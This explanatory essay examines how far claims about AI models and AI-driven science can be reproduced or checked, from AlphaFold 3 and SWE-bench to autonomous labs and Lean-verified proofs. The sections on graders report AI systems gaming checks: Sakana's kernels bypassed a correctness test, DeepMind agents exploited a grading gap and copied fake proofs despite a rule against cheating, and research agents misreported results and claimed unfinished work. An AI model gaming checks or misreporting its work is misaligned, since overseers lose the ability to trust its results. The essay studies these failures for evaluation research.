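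OpenFold3 is the most open of the AlphaFold 3 copies. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium, made up of academic and industrial groups, released the model's training data, training code, weights and evaluation scripts. Outsiders can therefore repeat OpenFold3's training, which nobody outside DeepMind can do for AlphaFold 3. The consortium described OpenFold3's performance as competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most types of molecule, but its software page still lists full parity as a goal.

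Overall, this was a successful replication. Several groups used the published design to build programs that performed nearly as well as the original, although most of the independent evidence still favoured AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. The work took months, as the letter had predicted. The signatories had never suspected that the result was wrong, and Wankowicz told GEN, in *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*, that she wanted access because it was "probably really good science".

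In January 2020, researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that their program for reading mammograms missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the radiologists who had originally read them. That October, Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected in the same journal that the paper included no code and too little detail about the training for anyone to rebuild the program. Google's team added some of the detail but did not release the model, arguing that regulators treat such programs as medical devices and that an unregulated release could lead to misuse.

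Researchers could apply for the British scans used in Google's study, but the American ones were not available. A worse result on another hospital's scans would not have shown that Google's figures were wrong. The public archive of protein structures probably helped researchers build copies of AlphaFold 3 as much as the pseudocode did.

### The version tested and the version released

An outsider with full access to a commercial model may still test a different version from the one that earned the published score. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, and said so in the small print. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

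LMArena could run that test because Meta had published the weights of the released version. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, so readers could see its chatty answers and judge what people had been voting for. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have been above the average by chance.

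A closed model runs only on the company's machines, so outsiders could not have made the same comparison without the company's help. The company can also change the model without changing its name or telling anyone, so two tests a month apart may involve different systems.

### Retired models

Companies also retire old models. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers published from 2022 to March 2026 and found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most-used language models, in 5,242 papers. Commercial closed models accounted for 78% of the mentions. In 42% of all mentions, the company had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to do so within two years.

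A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic retired it. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 for retirement on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after its release.

The 42% may be an underestimate. Wolfrath and colleagues excluded abstracts that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude" without a version, and nobody can rerun those studies unless the full paper gives the version. They also counted a model as available as long as its name was still in use, even if the company had changed the model itself. Their own study depends on a closed model, GPT-4o, which they used to read the abstracts.

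Slow publication adds to the problem. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) analysed 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median tested model was already 474 days old when the study appeared online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was available for only roughly 490 days, so a typical study of a model with that lifespan would come out just before the model was withdrawn.

Saved outputs can let readers check part of a study that can no longer be rerun. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that its researchers tried to contact every model they had used and found they could no longer run the study as specified. They had kept 293 raw outputs, from which anyone can redo several of the analyses. They write that half the paper would be "unfalsifiable" if they had kept only the summary tables. They also withdrew one finding after rechecking it. Raw outputs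 let a reader check the grading and the arithmetic, but not whether the model would have given similar answers on another day.

Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using models with public weights for work that must stay reproducible, and archiving the weights with the paper. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to justify their choice of model and to explain how it might undermine their conclusions. This is good advice for a study that could use any capable model, but it can't help someone check a lab's claim about its own closed model.

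### Old findings on new models

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and then looked for every work it had cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented citations.

The study, published in November 2026, did the same for 50 widely cited findings about language models. Queen and Zou ran each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend line to the results and estimated how much of the original effect remained on 30 September 2026. They counted a finding as "expired" if a fifth or less of the effect remained. For the fake citations, that would be a rate of 11% or lower.

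| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Social biases, inventing names of software packages, giving in to prompts designed to defeat safeguards |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models favouring their own answers when acting as graders |

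A verdict describes the trend across models, so some current models may still show an effect that has "expired". The 50 findings also may not be representative. Many of the expired ones concerned embarrassing failures that developers had strong reasons to fix, and less famous findings may last longer.

None of this shows that the original studies were wrong. Walters and Wilder measured how often GPT-3.5 invented citations in 2023. If a model from 2026 invents hardly any, the most likely explanation is that models have improved. To refute the original finding, someone would have to rerun GPT-3.5 under the same conditions and get far fewer fakes, or find a mistake in how Walters and Wilder counted them.

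The mistake is often in how people word the finding. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) gives the example of the statement that language models "achieve 68%", which turns a measurement of certain models at a certain time into a claim about all current models. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on Queen and Zou's study, Turner (2026) cites an April 2026 journal article which reported that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question. The researchers had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and acknowledged this limitation in their discussion.

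When a company retires a model, it becomes harder to tell whether a finding about that model is outdated or was always false. If the result doesn't replicate on any current model, outsiders can't rerun the experiment on the original to find out. A reassuring safety evaluation of one version is also only weak evidence about its successor.

### How much the labs disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI developers on what they tell the public. Its 2025 edition rated 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, 2025), and the average score was 40 out of 100 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Vishwarupe and colleagues note that six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, got zero for basic information about their models. No company adequately reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers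 can't use the published record to rule out contamination.

The average was lower than in the previous edition, but the researchers had added indicators and made several others stricter, so part of the fall may come from those changes. The index also measures disclosure, not accuracy, so a company with a low score may have reported every result correctly.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models in use and found uneven progress. It also observed that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead organisations to share information privately. Regulators may therefore know more than before without university researchers learning anything new.

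When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment. AISI and another British group, CETaS, published their own evaluations. Anthropic's policy is to minimize redactions in its risk reports and to give outside reviewers private versions. Even so, Vishwarupe and colleagues found that Anthropic had redacted key sections of the risk report and relied heavily on its own internal methods for testing capabilities. Outsiders could not reproduce the results that mattered for safety.

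Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this example because they consider it the most cooperative current disclosure. The outside evaluations and a reviewer's reading of the full report are both real evidence, but people who have only the public version can't tell whether the redacted passages support or complicate the conclusion.

### Are the reasons for secrecy good enough?

Labs have three main reasons for withholding material, and each is stronger for some items than for others.

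The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold questions about making a virus, or the detailed record of a successful hacking attempt. But a criminal would learn little from how many attempts the model had, who graded the answers or what score would have caused concern, so misuse is a poor reason to withhold those details. It is also not always the real reason for withholding material. In the AlphaFold 3 case, the journal cited biosecurity and the company cited commercial interests, and academics could get the weights six months later.

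Companies understandably want to keep their code and training data secret from competitors, but their commercial success does not benefit a paper's readers. Wankowicz and colleagues accept that companies may profit from their innovations, but object to a company using a journal's reputation to lend credibility to results that nobody can reproduce. They considered the disclosure in the AlphaFold 3 paper appropriate for an announcement on a company website rather than a journal article.

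Labs have good reason to keep test questions private while a test is in use, because published questions can end up in models' training data (contamination). A lab can still publish a sample of the questions, or the whole set once it stops using the test. Another option is sealed testing, in which neither side sees the other's material. Until the questions are public, readers have to trust the lab's judgment of their quality.

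Critics respond that a lab may keep its secrets but should then claim less. Vishwarupe and colleagues base a system of tiered disclosure on this idea. Under their system, a lab that can't show its evidence even to confidential reviewers could mention the result in its paper as background, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

That seems right, because even when a lab has an excellent reason for hiding its evidence, the reader still hasn't seen it. But a conference can enforce the rule only on papers that researchers submit, and a lab can make the same claim in a system card, which reviewers can't block.

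A strict rule might also lead companies to publish less. The AlphaFold 3 paper was useful even without code, since other groups used its description to build their own versions. But DeepMind could have posted that description as a preprint (a paper released before peer review), as the piece in Undark proposed. Those groups could have worked from the preprint, and *Nature* could have published the paper once the code was ready.

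A lab's safety claim is harder for outsiders to check than AlphaFold 3 was. Other groups could build Boltz-1 from DeepMind's description, but they can't build another Mythos Preview, so they have to rely on what Anthropic publishes and on the few evaluators it gives access to.

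## Tests and graders that measure the wrong thing

Outside researchers can reproduce a result exactly, and the claim can still be wrong if the test doesn't measure what the team says it does, just as a bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high gives the same wrong weight each time.

### The robotic laboratory that reported 41 new materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) described the A-Lab, where robots make and analyse powders without human help. The team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with Google DeepMind, gave it 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. Chemistry World reported that the A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and produced 41 new compounds, a success rate of 71%.

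For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make it. Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them, ground up the product and took an X-ray measurement. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, so each crystal structure produces its own pattern of peaks. Machine learning models used the pattern to estimate which compounds the powder contained, and in what proportions. Another program checked these estimates by *Rietveld refinement*, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The A-Lab moved on if the target made up more than half of the powder, and otherwise tried another recipe.

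A second laboratory with the same robots and software would probably have got the same patterns and drawn the same conclusions. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, asked instead whether the patterns were evidence of new materials, and concluded that the A-Lab had not made any.

They went through all 43 claimed compounds, including two that had needed human help. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the product. Of the other 36, which the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, 35 had at least one of these errors:

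| Error | Compounds (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| There is no evidence that the atoms are arranged as predicted, and a known compound has the same atoms arranged differently | 24 |
| The compound is the predicted one, but chemists had already reported it | 3 |

The most common error involved the difference between ordered and disordered crystals. Suppose certain positions in a crystal can hold either magnesium or nickel. In an *ordered* crystal, the two metals fill those positions in a fixed, repeating pattern. In a *disordered* one, they are scattered at random. The Materials Project, the database from which the team took its targets, contains only ordered structures, so an ordered version of a compound can look new even if chemists have been making the disordered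 version for decades. To show that it has made something new, a laboratory has to show that the atoms are in order.

X-ray diffraction can sometimes show whether a compound is ordered or disordered. For one compound of magnesium, manganese, nickel and oxygen, the predicted ordered structure should produce a particular peak at 59% of the height of the tallest peak, compared with 33% for the known disordered compound. The A-Lab's fit greatly overestimated that peak, which is evidence against the ordering.

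In other cases, the two versions produce nearly the same X-ray pattern. X-rays scatter off electrons, and tin and antimony atoms have almost the same number of them, so swapping the two metals barely changes the pattern. The A-Lab reported a lead, tin and antimony oxide as new, but Leeman and colleagues could explain its pattern with a known disordered compound and some tin oxide. Chemists had described the disordered versions of this oxide and four similar A-Lab compounds in the 1980s.

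Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, which lost some detail, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. But they don't need to prove exactly what was in each powder, because anyone who announces a new material has to show that known materials can't explain the evidence equally well. The A-Lab team had not shown this for most of these compounds.

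In an *Author Correction* that *Nature* published later, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that they had meant materials "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". Their reanalysis of the X-ray patterns by hand, which outside reviewers checked, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined, since they leave out the two compounds that needed human help. The team also dropped one compound that it had included in the training data by mistake.

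The corrected paper, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gives a success rate of 36 out of 57, or 63%. A summary line in the online version still lists 41 novel compounds out of 58.

The correction also treats a partly disordered version of the target as a success, so the most common error on Leeman and colleagues' list no longer counts against the A-Lab. That is reasonable if the claim is that robots can often make a requested compound. The hand analysis is decent evidence for this, although many of the samples contain prominent by-products. The paper no longer makes the claim of discovery that gave it its original title.

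The same problem still affects predictions of new materials. Juelsholt (2025) wrote in a seminar abstract, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, that prediction tools often mistake known disordered materials for new ordered ones. He discussed MatterGen, a Microsoft system that had predicted a new compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. When chemists made the compound, its metals were disordered.

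### Test data that overlaps the training data

A test of a machine learning program should use cases the program has not seen. *Data leakage* occurs when information from the test gets into the training, so the program does better on the test than it would in use.

The program at the invented hospital in Lyon detects pneumonia in 92% of the X-rays that show it. Suppose the test included 100 such X-rays, and 60 came from patients who also had other X-rays in the training data. The program recognises those patients' chests and gets all 60 right. It finds 32 of the other 40, or 80%. Its overall score is (60 + 32) / 100 = 92%, but a doctor should expect 80% for new patients.

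Leeds would reproduce the 92%, and Osaka's 80% would look like Osaka's mistake until someone checked whether the training and test data shared any patients.

Besides overlap between patients, leakage can come from information that a program wouldn't have in real use, such as a record of a drug that doctors give only after diagnosing the disease the program is supposed to predict. It can also occur when researchers process the training and test data together. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, found this in a prominent paper on predicting civil wars, where the researchers had filled in missing values using both sets at once, so the training data contained traces of the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected leakage in four papers on civil war prediction, none of which had errors that anyone could have caught by reading the paper. All four had reported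 that complex machine learning models beat an older statistical method, but after the corrections, the complex models were not substantively better.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their latest tally, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, dates from May 2024 and lists 41 reviews that found leakage, covering 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

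The total depends heavily on where people have looked. Of the 648 papers, 156 come from a single review of research on predicting court decisions, which examined 171 papers and found problems in those 156. Most fields have never had such a review, and Kapoor and Narayanan suspect in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that the true number is far higher. Publication in a prestigious journal is not much protection either. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone discovered its leakage.

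### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

In language models, this problem is called contamination, and it is harder to detect. The Lyon researchers could compare two lists of patients, but someone testing a commercial language model usually can't see its training data.

SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed to contamination because its 500 tasks come from real bugs and requests in 12 public Python projects, and the human programmers' solutions are public too. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the repair, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older set and keeping the best.

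In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

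They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, which works out at 82 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail. One test required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
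- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI had picked problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But those 82 problems alone make up 16% of the 500. If a model could not pass any of them without inside knowledge, it could score at most about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had already reached.

Some models had information about the tasks that wasn't in their prompts. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced that option. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task to draw out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini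 3 Flash Preview reproduced parts of the task's description and the exact fix.

GPT-5 had the answers while it was asking the questions, so it might have given some away. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the worst cases. The audit shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't estimate how much that raised each model's score.

The two flaws make each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the task never states, a model that remembers the original fix passes where a good programmer fails. The 31 near-impossible tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

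According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks was a key part of how OpenAI judged whether a model had reached a "Medium" risk level for acting autonomously. In such an evaluation, tests that reject correct work would make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is, while contamination would make it look more capable, and the two errors may not cancel out.

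Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI is also investing in tests with privately written questions.

### Systems that got past their graders

OpenAI's narrow tests rejected good solutions. A grader can also accept bad ones, and an AI system that makes thousands of attempts is likely to produce some that the grader wrongly accepts. If the system keeps whatever scores best, it will favour attempts that exploit the grader's mistakes.

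In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's GPUs. It used a language model to write many versions and kept the fastest ones that passed a correctness check. Sakana AI reported that the system had sped up 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times and gains of 50 times or more on some. The company also advertised speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

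Outsiders tested the kernels and could not confirm the speed-ups. One of them learned that the system had found a flaw in the testing program that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana admitted this within days, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The newsletter Import AI (2025) wrote that the system had "marked its own homework". A kernel that skips most of its calculation runs very fast, so the largest speed-ups most needed checking.

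The public benchmark KernelBench had the same weakness as Sakana's own software. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) gives examples of faulty kernels that passed the benchmark's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter test.

Sakana had published about 30,000 of its kernels, which helped outsiders find the problem and let later researchers work around it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared a new system with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers took Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel and checked whether it had gamed the test. If it had, they moved on to the next fastest.

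A Google DeepMind experiment in 2026 showed how quickly such a trick can spread. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that researchers gave 71 unproved mathematical statements to 100 AI agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They could message each other, and every proof the grader accepted went into a library they could all read. The instructions forbade cheating and said any attempt would earn no credit, but only the grader enforced the rule.

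In about an hour, the agents solved 37 of the 71 problems. Then one agent found a gap in the grading program, outside Lean itself, that let it accept unproved statements. The grader put the fake proof in the library, where other agents found and copied it. Within 27 minutes, the agents had received credit for all 71 problems. Someone who looked only at the grader's verdicts would have thought the agents had solved nearly twice as many problems as they had.

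About 14% of the agents cheated, and around a quarter acted against the cheating by checking other agents' work, refusing to take part or filing complaints. DeepMind's researchers had set out to study how agents collaborate, so this is one case rather than an estimate of how often agents cheat. It does show the danger of letting a grader decide what other agents learn from, because one wrong verdict can lead to many more.

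### Judging research by the finished paper

Most readers of a scientific result see only the final write-up. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, tested how far readers can trust write-ups by AI agents. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and set conditions for a good follow-up. Nine AI agents then attempted all 15, running the experiments on a computer and writing a paper about each. They had no time limit and knew the conditions in advance.

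None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check that compared each paper with the agent's code and logs. The counts below overlap because many papers had more than one defect.

| Defect | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code don't match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
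| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
| The code contains results typed in by hand | 2 |

A paper failed if it violated any one of the criteria. If papers were allowed to fail up to a tenth of the criteria, 104 would still fail. All 21 passes came from three agents. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, had none. The failure rate will probably keep falling as models improve.

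The agents often misjudged their own work. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 of them the agent had accepted a limited check as proof that everything was in order. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a second program to check that everything had finished, but this program used the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so it showed 41 of 41 runs complete despite the four missing experiments.

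The integrity failures seem to have come mostly from misreported numbers rather than invented data. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 211 reported results from 17 or 18 of the papers back to the agents' files and found 53 without proper support. In 47 of those cases, the number existed in the files but belonged to something else. One paper credited its new method with the baseline's score, and another reported the result of a single run as an average over three. The other six numbers were missing from the files, though some may have been quotations from earlier research or calculations that the agent never saved.

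Misplaced numbers are easy to miss. An auditor who only checks whether each number appears somewhere in the files would accept about nine in ten of the unsupported ones. The auditor also has to establish which run produced the number and whether that run was the experiment described in the paper. In one case from the official grading, a paper described 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320, a mismatch that could not be found by reading the paper alone.

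The official grader was an AI model, GPT-6 Astra. Lee and colleagues tested it by asking the scientists to review some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them. The grader agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgements about whether a paper had achieved its scientific goal. That is good evidence for those verdicts, but it doesn't test the integrity check, which depends on code and logs rather than the papers the scientists reviewed.

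Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second grader, Claude Opus 5.5, repeat the integrity check on 30 of the papers. It passed 12, while the official grader had passed six. Most of these papers still seem to have defects, but the exact figure of 114 depends on the grader.

Someone reading a system card sees only the final write-up, like someone who has one of the 135 papers without its code or logs. The failure rates in this study are for its agents, not for the people who write system cards, so they don't measure how often labs make mistakes.

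### Can a flawed benchmark still rank models?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book about benchmarks, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he argues that they are fundamentally broken but have driven progress anyway. For example, in 2012 a neural network easily beat other programs on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, and helped start the boom in deep learning. Researchers who took that ranking as a sign that they should pursue neural networks were right.

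This is possible because a test can give every model the wrong score and still rank the models correctly. Suppose three models can solve 80%, 70% and 60% of programming problems, but faulty tests reject a fifth of each model's correct solutions. Their scores fall to 64%, 56% and 48%. All three scores are too low, but a buyer who picks the top scorer still gets the best model.

Results from the two graders in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' comparison give some support to this idea. The table shows the average share of integrity criteria that each grader marked as failed.

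| Agents' developer | GPT-6 Astra as grader | Claude Opus 5.5 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The graders passed different numbers of papers but ranked the three groups in the same order. OpenAI's agents came out best even when Anthropic's model, Opus 5.5, was the grader, which is reassuring. But thirty papers are too few to show that the order would hold across the whole benchmark. Opus 5.5 was also most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which may be chance.

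A ranking is much less reliable when a flaw affects some models more than others. If the weakest of the three invented models gained 20 points from memorised answers, its score would rise from 48% to 68% and it would come first. OpenAI found contamination in models from all three companies it examined, though the amount may have differed between them. The AI CUDA Engineer would have had an unfair lead over any system that hadn't found the flaw in the testing program.

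Rankings are also of limited use in safety decisions. Someone choosing a programming assistant mainly needs to know which model is better, but a lab that says its model is below a danger threshold needs an accurate score, because even the lowest-ranked model may be above the threshold.

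## Why a proof is easier to check than a safety evaluation

A stranger can check a mathematical proof without knowing who or what wrote it, what it cost or how many earlier attempts failed. In autumn 2026 OpenAI published machine-written solutions to hundreds of open problems, and readers can verify many of them without trusting the company. No safety evaluation can be checked this way, partly because of secrecy and partly because a safety evaluation usually has to show that a model *can't* do something.

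### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. For example, a file might define an even number as a whole number added to itself, and state that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof takes two even numbers, m + m and n + n, and rewrites their sum as (m + n) + (m + n), which is a whole number added to itself. A small program called the *kernel* checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the earlier steps and the axioms. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof, however convincing it looks to a person.

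The kernel can't check whether the statement means what people think it means. If a slip in the definitions made a theorem apply only to numbers that are both even and odd, the proof would pass and the theorem would be worthless. So a person has to read the definitions and the statement, though not the proof, and that can be a small job. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a result from October about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The paper on that result is 199 pages long, but the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for a mistake or a trick. Someone outside OpenAI has already rerun the check.

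### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen split each matrix into four blocks and found a way to combine them with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this method inside each block, and then inside the smaller blocks, reduces the total to about n^2.81, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can get arbitrarily close to. By 2026 researchers had shown that it was below 2.3712, and many expected it to be 2.

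OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. A paper in October showed that methods can achieve this exponent, and one in November showed that none can achieve a lower one. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, found the Lean statement of the result short and readable. It defines a program as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each operation as one step, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. OpenAI set the statement up for Comparator, a tool that checks that a proof establishes exactly the given statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Without the axiom check, a proof could add its own conclusion as an extra axiom, and Lean's kernel would still accept it.

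The Lean version covers slightly less than the paper. It leaves out division, although Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent for infinite number systems such as the fractions. It also leaves out the paper's exact bound for each size of matrix. By that bound, multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes at least 500 million multiplications or divisions. The usual method takes a trillion multiplications.

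Outsiders have also proved the October half of the result in their own ways. OpenAI's argument showed that fast algorithms exist but did not construct one. Within a month, Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave explicit algorithms.

Pass builds on a trick from OpenAI's paper for multiplying polynomials. Suppose we want to multiply the same polynomial A by three others, P₁, P₂ and P₃. Two multiplications can be enough, because the terms with P₂ cancel:

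A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) = AP₁ − z²AP₃

If AP₁ is short enough to end before the z² term begins, we can read it straight off the result. Subtracting it from the first product gives AP₂, and a second subtraction gives AP₃. This saves nothing yet, because the combined polynomials are longer than the original ones. But with more polynomials, a gap opens up between the two terms on the right, and Pass fits part of one more product into it. In general, c multiplications then do the work of c + 2. Repeating this in many variables gives a method for any exponent above

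(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is 2.367, which is below the old record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. The method has no practical use because it would save computation only on impossibly large matrices.

Running OpenAI's Lean file is a reproduction, and Pass's proof is close to a replication, although it borrows OpenAI's starting point. Neither requires access to the model, its training data or its prompts. In the chip placement dispute, outsiders have tried for years and have much of the code, but they still can't test the original result on the original blocks.

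### Predictions made before the answers are public

Most scientific claims have no proof, but some fields can arrange a test that is almost as hard to argue with. One example is CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, held every two years since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories that have just worked out a structure, or soon will, to hold it back. Contestants receive only the protein's sequence (the order of its building blocks) and submit their predictions before the structure becomes public. Independent assessors, who see group numbers instead of names, then compare each prediction with the measured structure.

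Because the answers aren't public, nobody can train a program on them, which rules out contamination. The rules also limit the advantage of repeated attempts. A group may submit up to five predictions for each protein, but it has to name its first choice in advance, and the main ranking uses that one.

The main score averages four percentages: the shares of a protein's building blocks that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom. A prediction with shares of 60%, 80%, 90% and 98% would score 82. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and the organisers considered about 90 comparable with a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins, its median was 87. Its typical error along a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the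 next best group.

One of the proteins came from Andrei Lupas and his colleagues in Germany, who had spent about ten years trying to work out its structure from their measurements. With AlphaFold 2's prediction as a guide, they did it in half an hour.

DeepMind didn't release AlphaFold 2's code until July 2021, more than seven months after the CASP results. By then biologists had rightly accepted that the predictions were accurate. But the CASP results didn't show how AlphaFold 2 worked or how much computing it had used. DeepMind's team had also intervened manually on a few proteins, which outsiders know because DeepMind disclosed it. Biologists had much more reason to ask for AlphaFold 3's code, because DeepMind tested that model itself.

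### What a correct proof leaves out

OpenAI's mathematical results have the same limitation. Anyone with the Lean file can check that a theorem is true, but only the lab's records can support the claim that its model found the proof unaided, at a given cost and after a given number of failures.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some point. Scientific American reported that the Lean certificate all but guaranteed the proof was correct. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken on the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied it. Twenty-four winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, wrote a letter of objection, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians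 are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (2026). The dispute doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, but how the work began matters to the people who were working on the problem and to anyone who wants to know what the model can do without human hints.

In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The table separates the claims about them, using figures collected by Leech and colleagues.

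| Claim | What outsiders have to go on |
|---|---|
| The theorems are true | Complete Lean proofs for 42%, ordinary written proofs for the rest |
| The model found the proofs by itself | The prompts, and summaries of the model's attempts, for ten results |
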